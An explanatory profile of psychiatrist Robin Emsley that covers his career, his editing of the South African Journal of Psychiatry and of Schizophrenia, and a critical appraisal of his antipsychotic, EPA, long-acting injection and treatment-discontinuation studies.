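# Robin Emsley: psychiatrist, schizophrenia researcher and journal editor

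## Training, university posts and journals edited

Robin Emsley is a South African psychiatrist who has spent most of his career studying schizophrenia and the drugs that treat it. He headed the psychiatry department at Stellenbosch University, where he also ran a research programme on psychosis and is now an emeritus professor. In April 2022 he became editor of *Schizophrenia*, the journal of an international society of researchers in the field. Readers outside psychiatry may know him for a short editorial of August 2023 objecting to the word "hallucinations" for the false references ChatGPT had given him.

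### The illness and its treatment

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. The person may hallucinate, which means perceiving something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room, or have delusions, which are fixed false beliefs. Schizophrenia is a long-term illness that causes episodes of psychosis, loss of motivation and problems with thinking. PsySSA (2026), the Psychological Society of South Africa, also lists withdrawal from daily life among the symptoms, and notes that the word "hallucination" in "AI hallucination" comes from psychiatry.

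About one in 100 South Africans has schizophrenia, according to Stellenbosch University's *Clinicians point systemic barriers behind schizophrenia relapse*. Psychosis is more common, since people with other illnesses, such as bipolar disorder, can also become psychotic. Segar (2026), in *New Africa-wide network launched to advance psychosis research*, reports that 1 to 4.4 percent of people in Africa experience psychosis in their lifetime.

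A first episode is the first time a patient becomes psychotic and is treated for it. Researchers value first-episode patients because years of illness and medication have not yet complicated the findings. The standard treatment is an antipsychotic, a drug that reduces psychotic symptoms mainly by blocking the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger. Haloperidol is one of the older antipsychotics, while risperidone and quetiapine are newer. Most patients take antipsychotics as daily tablets. A nurse or doctor can instead give a long-acting injection every few weeks, so that treatment does not depend on the patient remembering or agreeing to take a tablet every day.

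Many patients who start treatment reach remission, a sustained period in which the main symptoms are mild or absent. Relapse is the return of psychotic symptoms after improvement. The threshold for relapse varies between studies, so their relapse rates are not strictly comparable. As a rough guide, Stellenbosch University reports that one in three South Africans with schizophrenia relapse within a year of diagnosis.

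### Training and the choice of schizophrenia

Emsley earned his medical and psychiatry degrees at different South African universities, as the Schizophrenia International Research Society (SIRS) noted when it appointed him editor. Stellenbosch University's *Psychosis Research Group* lists five qualifications: a medical degree (MBChB), a master's in psychiatry, a fellowship of the country's college of psychiatrists, and two doctorates, a DMed and a DSc.

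Emsley's first doctoral thesis, *Arginine vasopressin hypersecretion and impaired water excretion in psychiatric disorders* (Stellenbosch, 1987), concerns vasopressin, the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Some psychiatric patients drink too much water and excrete too little, which dilutes the sodium in their blood and can be fatal in severe cases. The topic had little to do with the work that later made him known, but he remained interested in it for years. In one later experiment, he and his colleagues gave acutely psychotic patients a large amount of water to drink, then measured how well they excreted it and how much vasopressin they produced.

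That experiment appears in *Studies in the psychopathology, neurobiology and psychopharmacology of schizophrenia* (2008), the thesis for his Stellenbosch DSc. Universities usually award the Doctor of Science, a senior degree, for a body of research instead of a single project, so the thesis is broad. In the part on symptoms, Emsley used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which symptoms tend to occur together, on a large group of Xhosa patients. He compared the groupings with those from other parts of the world to see whether culture altered them, and found that it mostly did not. Another part covers water balance and minor neurological signs. The longest part reports drug studies, including multinational trials in which he was a principal investigator. Those trials generally favoured the newer antipsychotics.

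Emsley says the choice to study schizophrenia was not difficult. In the early 1980s he had just qualified as a psychiatrist, wanted an academic career and was working in a state psychiatric hospital where most of the patients coming in had schizophrenia. They improved on treatment and went home, but were back a few weeks or months later. He and his colleagues set out to learn what decided how such patients fared. The most important factor they found was that patients stopped their medication soon after discharge. The second was illicit drug use, chiefly cannabis and crystal methamphetamine. Patients gave various reasons for stopping their medication, but in his view none of them believed they needed treatment, which he regards as a core feature of the illness. This reasoning later led him to long-acting injections.

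He wrote this account some forty years later, for a society that was giving him an award, and other records show a less direct path to his work on relapse. His doctoral research in the 1980s was about a hormone. Stellenbosch University dates the research programme to the mid-1990s, when it focused on drug research in general, and the long follow-up of first-episode patients to 2008. These records don't contradict him, but they suggest that seeing patients repeatedly readmitted to the hospital motivated him early on, and that relapse became the centre of his research much later.

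Not everyone at Stellenbosch now shares Emsley's emphasis. Retha Smit, a researcher in the group he used to lead, and her colleagues studied what healthcare workers think about relapse. Stellenbosch University reports that the workers saw missed medication as a symptom of deeper structural problems rather than the root cause. The study recorded opinions, and a patient can both doubt the need for treatment and face a clinic that makes it hard to get. But the two explanations suggest different remedies, because an injection helps a patient who will not take tablets but does much less for one whose clinic is the problem.

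### Posts and awards

Emsley was head of psychiatry at Stellenbosch when Soraya Seedat, then a junior doctor, wrote to him out of the blue about a place. A mentor in Durban had told her the department was a leading one. She joined in 1993 as a registrar, a psychiatrist in training, and later succeeded him as head. Spotlight's *Face to Face* (2023), a profile of Seedat, reports that a bright abstract painting by a patient with schizophrenia, left from Emsley's tenure, still hung behind her desk.

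He also led the department's research on psychosis. Stellenbosch University's *Department of Psychiatry SU 2021 year in review* (2021) still listed him among the heads of its research programmes in December of that year. Laila Asmal has since become director of the group, and Emsley has stayed on as a consultant. This research depends on seeing the same patients repeatedly for years, and the group has employed a driver since 2009 to bring participants in from clinics and hospital wards.

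Alongside these posts he held an endowed chair. It is meant to make schizophrenia research more visible and create research opportunities for staff and students, according to Stellenbosch University's *Sarah Turoff Endowed Chair in Schizophrenia Research*.

Two awards came close together. In 2021 the World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry gave lifetime achievement awards to Emsley and to Peter Riederer of Germany. The WFSBP reserves this prize for senior scientists whose life's work has significantly influenced biological psychiatry. He was not the first South African to receive it, since Dan Stein had done so in the previous round. (Stein died in 2025, and Emsley was among those who signed Wegener, Lerer and colleagues (2026), in *In memoriam*, so he was still publishing at the start of 2026.)

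The second award, from the Schizophrenia International Research Society (SIRS) in 2022, was for service to the society more than for research. He had worked on its ethics, education and membership committees and was co-chairing the programme of that year's congress. In the society's *2022 Distinguished Service Award*, Paola Dazzan, a fellow psychiatrist, described his career as a story of building research excellence in Africa. Emsley argued in his own message that countries with few resources, including his own, should not leave meaningful research to wealthy ones.

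Emsley argued that doing research gives people better skills and more motivation, and that a country can build excellent services around such people. This argument would hold even if every finding from Europe or North America applied in Cape Town. His own programme offers some support for it. Medical Brief describes the career of one member, the psychiatrist Lebogang Phahladira, who joined Stellenbosch after specialist training at the University of Cape Town, took a PhD on the long-term outcomes of schizophrenia, and still teaches and does research there. A single career cannot show that services improved, however, and progress across the continent looks slow. Segar reports that at the first meeting of the Africa Psychosis Research Network, Asmal said African research on psychosis remained largely fragmented and disconnected.

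### The South African Journal of Psychiatry

Emsley had been a journal editor long before 2022. In the early 1990s he led the discussion about founding a national psychiatry journal at an executive meeting of the South African Society of Psychiatrists. Van Staden (2017), who sat in on that meeting as a trainee, describes it in *Achievements hitherto and a new editorial team* and credits Emsley with pioneering the route to the *South African Journal of Psychiatry*. Cliff Allwood edited the journal first and Emsley second, and between them they covered its first 12 years. Werdie van Staden then took over. The editorial that accompanied the change, *Changing the editorial guard* (van Niekerk, 2006), appeared in June 2006, so Emsley's editorship ended at about that date.

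The journal was small when Emsley handed it on. Around 2007 its editors had about half a dozen articles in hand at any one time, and by 2017 they had about 70. Most of its listings in the big international indexes also came after 2006. This account comes from van Staden, who was describing his own decade in charge and had some reason to sharpen the contrast, but the overall picture seems fair. Emsley got a national journal started and kept it going, and it grew later under van Staden.

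### Editing *Schizophrenia*

The journal he took over in 2022 began in 2015 as *npj Schizophrenia*, one of the Nature Partner Journals, which Springer Nature publishes with outside partners, in this case SIRS. It appears only online and is free to read; authors pay a charge when the editors accept their paper. It covers schizophrenia and other forms of psychosis, from molecular research to social research and treatment.

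James Meador-Woodruff edited *npj Schizophrenia* from the start. The Schizophrenia International Research Society (SIRS) had planned to look for his successor in 2021 but postponed the search because of changes in how the journal was run. On 7 January 2022, SIRS announced that the journal had been renamed *Schizophrenia* and that the search would reopen within weeks. A committee of the society's executive officers and four invited members recommended Emsley in March, with the publisher's support, and SIRS announced his appointment in Florence on 7 April. He shadowed Meador-Woodruff until June.

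He was an inside candidate. He had sat on the journal's editorial board under its old name, and SIRS announced his appointment at the congress whose programme he had co-chaired and where he received his service award. SIRS reports that the committee had many exceptional applications to choose from.

In *Editorial*, published on 18 June, Emsley (2022) set out his aims as editor. His highest priority was a steady supply of good papers. He wanted submissions from every branch of schizophrenia research, including sociology, and from people with the illness and their carers. He had noticed that mental health workers who work with psychotic patients are a much larger potential readership than researchers but get little from highly technical papers, so he promised to commission reviews and commentaries explaining the clinical meaning of new work. He also planned to help young researchers with their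 careers and to look for good research groups outside North America and Europe, whose work, he wrote, often goes unnoticed. This last aim continued his earlier argument about poorer countries, which he could now act on as editor. He also asked for more willingness to step back from the data and challenge existing concepts.

His progress is hard to judge from outside. The Schizophrenia International Research Society counts 345,683 downloads of the journal's papers in 2022 and 416,925 in 2023, his first full year, a rise of about 21 percent. The journal's impact factor, roughly the number of times other papers cite an average recent article in a year, rose only slightly, from 5.2 in mid-2021, before he arrived, to 5.4 in the latest figure the society gives. The change is also weak evidence of Emsley's effect on the journal. If the newer figure is for 2023, as the download counts beside it suggest,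 it covers papers from 2021 and 2022, many of which Meador-Woodruff must have accepted.

Neither number measures progress on the aims that were most his own. To test those, someone would have to count the journal's authors by country, and its papers by or for patients, carers and clinicians, before and after 2022. Emsley's video interviews with researchers about their work are small signs of effort, and they fit his wish to reach people who will not read the papers. But a themed collection that the journal opened in 2026 is on brain-imaging markers of psychosis, and Anticevic (2026), in *Call for Papers*, invited imaging specialists to write for it. This is one of the field's more technical subjects, though a single collection is limited evidence of the journal's direction.

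It is not certain that Emsley is still editor. In July 2026 the Schizophrenia International Research Society named no successor on its page about the journal and called him Principal Editor, but only in the captions to undated videos. The most recent news item on the page was his own appointment, so the page is weak evidence that he held the post even in July, and it does not show who held it later in the year.

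## Randomised trials of antipsychotics and omega-3 supplements

Most of Emsley's trials tested whether one treatment works better than another. Comparing patients who already take different drugs doesn't answer this, because doctors may give one drug to their sicker patients. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and chance matters less as the groups get bigger. Blinding is used because people who know what a patient is taking may rate that patient more kindly or harshly. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the raters know. In a single-blind trial, only one side is unaware, here the raters. Neither randomisation nor blinding helps much if many patients drop out, or if the researchers compare a new drug with an unsuitable dose of an old one.

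### Risperidone against haloperidol in the first episode

The largest of these trials was a double-blind comparison of risperidone and haloperidol, published in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 2005 with Emsley as a co-author. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary Janssen developed risperidone, sponsored it. Between 1996 and 2000 the investigators enrolled 559 people aged 16 to 45 in 11 countries. None had met the criteria for the illness for more than a year, and none had taken antipsychotics for 12 weeks or more in total. Treatment continued until two years after the last person enrolled, so the first participants could stay for almost six years.

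Everyone started on 1 mg a day, and most could take no more than 4 mg. These low doses made the comparison fairer to haloperidol, because high doses of it cause more side effects and so make a newer drug look better. The investigators measured symptoms with the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which a clinician rates 30 symptoms, and counted a fall of more than 20 percent in the total score as improvement.

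| | Risperidone | Haloperidol |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 278 | 277 |
| Average daily dose | 3.3 mg | 2.9 mg |
| Median time on treatment | 192 days | 218 days |
| Improved | 75.5% | 77.8% |
| Relapsed, among those who improved | 42.1% | 54.7% |
| Median time to relapse | 466 days | 205 days |
| Weight gain at three months | 4.6 kg | 3.5 kg |
| Weight gain at last measurement | 7.5 kg | 6.5 kg |
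| Abnormally high prolactin | 73.8% | 49.8% |

Risperidone and haloperidol reduced symptoms about equally well, but among patients who improved, fewer later relapsed on risperidone. Taken at face value, the figures mean one fewer relapse for every eight such patients who took risperidone instead of haloperidol. The definition of relapse was broad and could be met by a 25 percent rise in the PANSS score, self-injury, serious violence or a clinician's judgement that the patient was much worse.

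The relapse result is less certain than the symptom result. Half the patients in each group had stopped the trial drug within about seven months, and the analysis followed people only until they stopped. The comparison therefore depends on the assumption that patients who stopped would have relapsed at the same rate as those who continued, which nobody can check. The advantage also does not clearly extend to other newer drugs. A two-year trial of olanzapine against low-dose haloperidol, also in first-episode patients, found more remission on olanzapine but no difference in relapse.

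Patients on haloperidol had more stiffness, tremor and restlessness than those on risperidone, even at these low doses. New involuntary movements were also more common on haloperidol, but persistent ones were not. Risperidone raised prolactin, the hormone that stimulates milk production, and 14 patients taking it reported related problems such as breast growth, compared with one on haloperidol. All three suicides in the trial were in the haloperidol group, but that is too few to support a conclusion about either drug.

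### Two trials of EPA

Eicosapentaenoic acid (EPA) is an omega-3 fatty acid found in oily fish. In one theory of schizophrenia, an overactive enzyme removes fatty acids from nerve cell membranes, and EPA might help by inhibiting that enzyme. Emsley took up the idea after discussions with David Horrobin, an early advocate of omega-3 treatment in psychiatry. He hoped EPA would be an affordable supplement to ordinary drugs.

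*A Placebo-Controlled Trial of Omega-3 Fatty Acid (Ethyl Eicosapentaenoic Acid) Supplementation* (2001) had already found that EPA worked no better than a placebo. In the trial, 87 patients with lingering symptoms took either 3 g a day of ethyl-EPA, a purified form of EPA, or a placebo for 16 weeks.

Emsley's first trial, published in 2002, was smaller and had the opposite result. He and his colleagues gave 40 patients whose psychotic symptoms had persisted despite treatment either 3 g a day of ethyl-EPA or a placebo for 12 weeks, in addition to their usual medication. Psychotic symptoms and involuntary movements improved significantly more on EPA.

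van Rensburg, Smuts and colleagues (2009), in *Changes in erythrocyte membrane fatty acids during a clinical trial*, a paper Emsley co-wrote, analysed blood from 32 of these patients, 16 in each group. Their figures put the benefit in proportion. Four patients on EPA had improved by more than 20 percent, and so had one on placebo. EPA levels in the membranes of red blood cells rose about thirteenfold in the treated group, so the patients had clearly taken and absorbed it, and those whose levels rose most tended to improve most. But that calculation combined the two groups. If the EPA group did better for any reason, luck included, the correlation would probably appear anyway, so it adds little to the original result. Improvement in involuntary movements did not track EPA levels at all.

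The second trial directly tested the effect on tardive dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that can follow long antipsychotic treatment. In *The effects of eicosapentaenoic acid in tardive dyskinesia*, Emsley, Niehaus and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 84 patients with the condition to 2 g a day of ethyl-EPA or placebo for 12 weeks, double-blind. The movements lessened in both groups, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.4, meaning chance would often produce a gap this large even if EPA did nothing). Forty-five percent of the EPA group and 32 percent of the placebo group improved by at least 30 percent, a difference that was also not significant. According to Emsley's 2008 thesis, *Studies in the psychopathology, neurobiology and psychopharmacology of schizophrenia*, EPA did not help psychotic symptoms in this trial either.

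This is common with small positive trials. With 40 patients, chance can shift the averages considerably, so a small trial usually reaches statistical significance only when its estimate of the benefit is large. Such estimates tend to be too high, and a repeat trial then finds a smaller benefit, or none if there was no benefit to begin with. Without its placebo group, the second trial would have looked like a success.

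The second trial, however, used a lower dose and recruited patients for their dyskinesia rather than their psychosis. Emsley and colleagues suggested that the dose might have been too low, the trial too small or the dyskinesia too long-standing, or that EPA might not work for this condition. An analysis they ran after seeing the data found greater improvement on EPA at first, but the difference did not last beyond six weeks. A modest benefit remains possible, though the trial gives little reason to expect one.

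After the 12 blinded weeks, 47 patients entered a further 40 weeks in which they all knew they were taking EPA. Without a comparison group, this phase provided little evidence about whether EPA worked, but it provided safety data. *Safety of the omega-3 fatty acid, eicosapentaenoic acid (EPA) in psychiatric patients* (2008) reports a modest rise in body mass index and a fall in total cholesterol, including HDL ("good") cholesterol. In the blinded phase, bleeding time had lengthened in the EPA group, but the difference from placebo was not significant.

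Emsley published both trials, which deserves credit because disappointing results often go unpublished. He was slower to give up the idea that EPA could help. The 2009 blood study acknowledged that the second trial had not repeated the effect on movements, yet it still concluded that EPA may be an effective add-on treatment for schizophrenia. The Stanley Medical Research Institute's *Awarded Trial* record for another investigator's study, with a sample size of 200, reports a preliminary analysis in which patients on a low dose of EPA appeared to get worse relative to placebo. According to the institute, Emsley's third omega-3 trial, which added alpha-lipoic acid, stopped recruiting early because of high relapse rates.

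### Quetiapine against haloperidol

Emsley also led two trials of quetiapine. The first, *A comparison of the effects of quetiapine ('Seroquel') and haloperidol* (Emsley, Raniwalla and colleagues, 2000), was an international double-blind study of 288 patients who had responded only partly to older drugs. To confirm the partial response, the investigators first gave everyone fluphenazine, an older antipsychotic, for a month. The patients then took quetiapine (600 mg a day) or haloperidol (20 mg a day) for eight weeks.

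The main measure was the average change in PANSS score. Scores fell by 11.5 points on quetiapine and 8.9 on haloperidol, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). More patients responded to quetiapine, 52 percent against 38 percent, with response defined as a fall of at least 20 percent in score. The summary of Emsley's thesis reports the higher response rate but not the result on the main measure. Quetiapine also caused fewer movement side effects, and 83 percent of patients taking it ended with normal prolactin, against 21 percent on haloperidol.

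The design favoured quetiapine in two ways. The haloperidol dose was about seven times the average dose in the first-episode trial, which makes haloperidol's poor results on side effects less surprising. The patients had also just done badly on one older drug, so they were perhaps unlikely to do well on another. Choosing such patients is defensible, since doctors do have to decide whether to switch them to a different type of drug, but the result is weak evidence about patients in general.

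*Cost-effectiveness of an atypical conventional antipsychotic in South Africa* (Emsley and Booysen, 2004) then compared the costs of quetiapine and haloperidol in these partly responsive patients. Quetiapine was much more expensive to buy, but its total direct cost was equal to or lower than haloperidol's.

The other trial, *A Single-Blind, Randomized Trial Comparing Quetiapine and Haloperidol* (Emsley, Turner and colleagues, 2004), tested the two drugs as treatments for tardive dyskinesia over 50 weeks. The analysis covered 45 patients, 22 on quetiapine and 23 on haloperidol. Both groups improved; antipsychotics can suppress the involuntary movements they cause. Quetiapine did better on the clinicians' overall rating of the movements throughout the second half of the trial. On the more detailed movement scale, it was ahead at six and nine months but not at twelve.

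Dropout weakens the result. Ten patients left the quetiapine group and eight left the haloperidol group, most often because their psychosis had worsened. At 12 months, 6 of 11 quetiapine patients (55 percent) and 4 of 14 haloperidol patients (28 percent) had responded. Counting everyone without a 12-month rating as a non-responder lowers the rates to 27 and 17 percent. The trial also had no placebo group and did not test whether the improvement lasted after patients stopped the drug. Artukoglu, Li and colleagues (2020) searched only for placebo-controlled trials for their review, *Pharmacologic Treatment of Tardive Dyskinesia*, so this one would not have qualified.

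### Symptom groups and ethnic differences

Two further papers used trial data to answer questions the trials were not designed to test. *The factor structure for the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS)* (Emsley, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2003) examined which symptoms occur together early in the illness, when patients have had very little medication. Earlier work had mostly used long-term patients. The scores came from the start of a single 11-country drug trial, almost certainly the risperidone one. The thesis describes a separate group of motor symptoms that is present in untreated patients but disappears once treatment begins. The scores were recorded before treatment, so random assignment does not strengthen the finding and the choice of drug cannot have distorted it.

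The second, more contentious paper, *Ethnicity and Treatment Response in Schizophrenia* (Emsley, Roberts and colleagues, 2002), combined data on 192 South African patients from trials run between 1991 and 2000. After about six weeks, PANSS scores had fallen by an average of 29 percent in patients of mixed descent, 28 percent in black patients and 11 percent in white patients. Scores fell by at least 40 percent in 32 percent of patients of mixed descent, 24 percent of black patients and 9 percent of white patients.

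Emsley and colleagues suggested diet, nutrition, body mass, substance use and inherited differences in how the body breaks down drugs as possible explanations, since all of these can affect how a drug works. The trials had excluded patients with substance abuse, but the researchers had not measured the other factors. They also did not know which drug each patient had taken, because some of the trials were still blinded.

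Researchers cannot randomly assign ethnicity, so this comparison lacks the protection that randomisation gives to a comparison of drugs. Black patients began with an average score of 102 and white patients with 82. The paper attributed this difference mainly to black patients seeking help later, because treatment was harder for them to reach. Applying each group's average percentage fall to its starting score leaves both at about 73. Black patients may have improved more only because they were more ill at the start, and the analysis adjusted for age and sex but not for initial severity.

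A much larger study, *Ethnic differences in response to atypical antipsychotics in patients with schizophrenia* (Storosum, Steinz and colleagues, 2023), analysed 3,880 patients in 18 placebo-controlled trials. It found that the benefit of an antipsychotic over placebo was about the same in black and white patients, with or without adjustment for initial severity. The study had no separate group comparable to South Africans of mixed descent, and local differences in diet or access to care could still matter. But the 2002 paper's suggestion that black and mixed-descent patients may need lower doses now has little support.

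### Funding and declared interests

Some of the funding came from outside the drug industry. The South African Medical Research Council funded the first EPA trial, which used capsules from the company Laxdale, and partly supported the ethnicity analysis. The Stanley Medical Research Institute's *Awarded Trial* records list the second EPA trial as one of its grants. The Medical Research Council and Stellenbosch University partly funded the dyskinesia trial of quetiapine, while AstraZeneca, the drug's manufacturer, supplied the medication and monitored the study. The title of the 2000 quetiapine trial includes AstraZeneca's brand name for the drug.

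In the 2004 dyskinesia paper, Emsley declared that he had taken part in speakers' or advisory boards and received fees from AstraZeneca, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Janssen, Lundbeck, Organon and Pfizer. Such ties were common among psychiatrists who ran drug trials, and they are not evidence that he altered a result. The companies were rivals, so their fees gave him no obvious reason to prefer one newer drug to another. But haloperidol was long out of patent and no company had much to gain from it, so any bias would probably have favoured newer drugs over older ones. Such bias would be more likely to affect the choice of dose or which results a summary emphasises than to lead to false data. The high haloperidol dose and the thesis's summary of the 2000 trial both fit that pattern, though each has innocent explanations.

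### Do the newer drugs have important advantages?

Emsley's 2008 thesis concluded that newer antipsychotics "have important efficacy and safety advantages over their predecessors". His trials support the safety claim for movement side effects. Patients on the newer drug had fewer of them in all three of his comparisons with haloperidol, including the first-episode trial, where the dose of haloperidol was low.

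The claim about efficacy is weaker. In his own trials, it depends on the relapse result for risperidone and the extra responders for quetiapine. A large US government trial published in 2005, before he submitted the thesis, found that perphenazine, an older drug, did about as well as most of the newer ones it tested. Later comparisons have mostly found modest differences in efficacy between antipsychotics, with clozapine as the main exception, and much larger differences in side effects.

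Weight gain and its metabolic consequences are the main drawback. The thesis warned that some newer drugs cause weight gain, poor control of blood sugar and unhealthy blood fats, but reported that quetiapine caused no significantly greater weight gain than haloperidol. The dyskinesia trial found this, but only 12 patients on quetiapine and 15 on haloperidol remained at 12 months, too few to rule out a difference that would matter to patients. Quetiapine is now generally considered to carry a moderate risk of weight gain, lower than that of olanzapine and clozapine.

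Older antipsychotics can also cause weight gain. First-episode patients on low-dose haloperidol gained an average of 6.5 kg, only a kilogram less than those on risperidone. For a young person starting treatment, it is therefore more useful to compare individual drugs by their risks of stiffness, raised prolactin and weight gain than to choose between old and new drugs.

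## Studies of relapse and long-acting injections

Emsley thinks patients relapse mainly because they stop taking their tablets, which led to his interest in long-acting injections. An injection keeps the drug in the body for some weeks, and staff know at once when a patient misses a dose. Doctors have usually kept injections for people who have relapsed several times. Emsley wanted to offer them at the start, when he thinks relapse is most likely, and to involve families in the decision.

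### Injections from the first episode

In the first Stellenbosch study, 50 newly diagnosed patients received risperidone injections every two weeks for two years. Emsley, Oosthuizen and colleagues (2008), in *Remission in patients with first-episode schizophrenia receiving assured antipsychotic medication*, found that 64 percent reached remission lasting at least six months. All but one of those 32 patients were still in remission at the end of the study.

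Bonginkosi Chiliza, then a psychiatrist in Emsley's department, led a larger study of flupenthixol decanoate, an older injection that South Africa's public clinics can readily supply. In *Combining depot antipsychotic with an assertive monitoring programme for treating first-episode schizophrenia*, Chiliza, Ojagbemi and colleagues (2016) report treating 207 patients for a year and following them closely. Remission was almost as common as in the risperidone study, and only ten patients met the criteria for treatment resistance.

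Neither study had a group taking tablets. In *Oral versus injectable antipsychotic treatment in early psychosis*, Emsley, Oosthuizen and colleagues tried to make up for this by comparing the 50 patients given risperidone injections with 47 others from the same site who had taken risperidone or haloperidol tablets in a separate trial.

| | Risperidone injection | Flupenthixol injection | Tablets |
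|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 207 | 47 |
| Length of study | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Stopped early | 26% | 28% | 70% |
| Reached remission | 64% | 60% | 40% |
| Relapsed, among those who responded | 9% | 19% | 42% |

These are large differences, but nobody assigned patients to injections or tablets at random. The tablet patients were in a randomised trial, almost certainly the double-blind one published in 2005, while everyone in the injection study knew what they were getting. Patients and doctors may give up sooner on a treatment they cannot identify. The two groups may also have differed in how ill they were, how much support they had or how willing they were to accept treatment. In Chiliza's study, the close follow-up might also have kept people well whatever form the drug took.

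First-episode patients also tend to do well on any antipsychotic. According to the review *Long-acting injectable antipsychotics for patients with first-episode and early-phase schizophrenia*, studies reported response rates of 40 to 87 percent in a first episode and 16 to 65 percent in later ones. The 82 percent response rate for flupenthixol is near the top of the first-episode range.

The injections had side effects. Patients on risperidone injections gained more weight than those on haloperidol tablets, and about as much as those on risperidone tablets. The review *Long-acting injectable antipsychotics for early psychosis* reports that 13 percent of patients in the flupenthixol study had akathisia, a distressing restlessness, and 14 percent had the stiffness and slowness typical of Parkinson's disease. *Extrapyramidal side effects in first-episode schizophrenia treated with flupenthixol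 decanoate* (Joubert, Chiliza and colleagues, 2021) describes fear of such movement problems as one barrier to using injections this early in the illness.

Randomised trials elsewhere have since made the comparison, with mixed results. Kenneth Subotnik and his colleagues in Los Angeles assigned 83 people with recent-onset schizophrenia to risperidone injections or tablets for a year. Psychiatric News (2015) reported that 5 percent relapsed on injections and 33 percent on tablets, and that symptoms were better controlled on injections. An American trial randomised whole clinics, and those offering monthly aripiprazole injections had fewer patients admitted to hospital. But a European trial of more than 500 people in the early years of the illness found no clear difference in how long patients stayed on injections or tablets.

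Recruitment is one likely reason for the disagreement. People who join a trial and keep its appointments are probably better than average at taking tablets, so injections have less room to help. Patients can also refuse the next injection, and in another American first-episode trial early injections seemed to delay the end of treatment without preventing it. On this evidence, injections probably help some first-episode patients, but by less than the Stellenbosch comparison suggests.

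### Stopping treatment after two years

Patients who have recovered from a first episode often ask when they can stop treatment. Guidelines at the time mostly recommended continuing for one to two years, partly because an estimated 10 to 20 percent of patients would never have a second episode. In *Symptom Recurrence Following Intermittent Treatment in First-Episode Schizophrenia*, Emsley, Oosthuizen and colleagues (2012) examined whether two years was enough by following 33 people who had completed the risperidone injection study.

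Of the 33 patients, 28 were in remission. None had relapsed in the previous two years, and their average PANSS score was 44.8, where 30 means no symptoms. The researchers offered to continue their treatment, but all 33 chose to stop. Those on more than the lowest dose reduced it over up to six weeks. The researchers assessed everyone every two months in the first year and every three months after that, and gave patients and families a telephone number they could call at any hour. Anyone whose psychosis returned restarted risperidone immediately.

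Symptoms had returned in 26 of the 33 patients by 12 months (79 percent), in 31 by 24 months (94 percent) and in 32 by 36 months (97 percent). The remaining patient was still well after 33 months but refused the last assessment. Twelve of the 32 went into hospital, some as a precaution.

With so few patients the percentages are imprecise. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95 percent interval for the 12-month figure. With p = 26/33 = 0.788, n = 33 and z = 1.96:

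- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.758
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.135

The interval therefore runs from about 62 to 89 percent. Even the lower end means that most such patients would relapse within a year.

The lack of a group that stayed on treatment is a bigger problem, because some of these patients would have relapsed anyway. A randomised trial in Hong Kong assigned 178 people who had recovered from a first episode and had at least a year of treatment to either quetiapine or placebo. Within a year 79 percent of the placebo group had relapsed, the same as the Stellenbosch figure, but so had 41 percent of those on quetiapine. Stopping the drug therefore accounted for about half of the relapses in the placebo group. Its share was probably larger in Cape Town, where the alternative was an injection that patients could not skip unnoticed, but the Stellenbosch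 study cannot show how much larger.

The average PANSS score at relapse was 87.4, almost double the starting level, so most relapses were not borderline cases. Two features of the study therefore explain little of the result. Everyone knew that treatment had stopped, so staff and families may have been quick to see trouble. The formal threshold for relapse was also fairly low, since a 25 percent rise in PANSS score was enough, which was only 11 points for the average patient.

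Emsley and his colleagues also tested whether age, sex, symptoms, insight, functioning or quality of life predicted early relapse, and none did. But with 26 early relapses and only seven other patients, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor.

### The 2013 argument about relapse

Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues (2013) built a general argument on these results in *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia*, which reviewed eight studies of stopping or reducing treatment after a first episode. Four found that symptoms returned in close to 80 percent of patients within a year, and two found about 95 percent within two years. The lower rates in other studies can be partly explained. In one Dutch trial, for example, 30 of the 65 patients assigned to stop treatment never did so, because their doctors feared they would get worse.

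A second year of treatment before stopping did not seem to protect patients from later relapse. The Stellenbosch patients had the longest treatment of any group and the highest relapse rate. But the groups come from separate studies with different patients, follow-up periods and definitions of relapse, so only a trial assigning patients to different lengths of treatment could settle the question.

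The review's most practical claim is that relapse comes on abruptly. A first episode, by contrast, often builds up over months or years. In the 33-patient study, scores were still low at the last visit before relapse, on average 38 days earlier, and families estimated that about 16 days passed between the first noticeable change and the relapse visit. If so, stopping the drug and restarting it at the first sign of trouble will often fail. But visits two or three months apart could easily miss a gradual decline, a limitation acknowledged in the review, and in an older British study three-quarters of relatives had noticed changes two to four weeks before relapse. That might be enough time for a service that sees its patients every week, but many clinics cannot see them that often.

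The most serious claim is that some patients stop responding to treatment after a relapse. Most patients who relapsed recovered once they went back on medication, but treatment failed in 16 percent of the first-episode group and 14 percent of a second group with longer illnesses. An earlier 15-year Dutch study also found that about one in six patients failed to recover from each episode.

The first-episode figure of 16 percent represents only about five people, because the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A Prospective Study of the Clinical Outcome Following Treatment Discontinuation After Remission* (2015) shows that 31 patients restarted injections. Half of them had improved by at least 20 percent within 39 days. By their last assessment, their average PANSS score had fallen from 86.5 to about 59, still well above the 45 at which they had stopped treatment. Part of that gap may reflect dropout,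 since only 14 people completed the two further years and the average includes people who left before they had time to recover.

Some psychiatrists believe that psychosis itself damages the brain, so that each relapse leaves the patient worse off. The review sets out the evidence on both sides. Three findings support the idea: people who go untreated for longer before their first diagnosis tend to do worse, first-episode patients respond better and to lower doses than patients who have had several episodes, and in one seven-year study patients with more relapses had deteriorated more. But a severe illness could cause both the relapses and the poor outcome.

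Against the idea, the review lists several findings:

- Symptoms quickly returned to their earlier level when patients restarted medication soon after a relapse.
- Patients with hard-to-treat schizophrenia who got worse during at least six weeks on placebo also returned to their earlier level, given enough time.
- Most patients with early psychosis improved over time, even if some responded poorly at first.
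- A review of the clinical and biological evidence that psychosis is toxic to the brain had found it wanting.
- About a quarter of patients have a poor long-term outcome, but few studies show the steady decline typical of a degenerative brain disease, and thinking ability does not appear to worsen over time.

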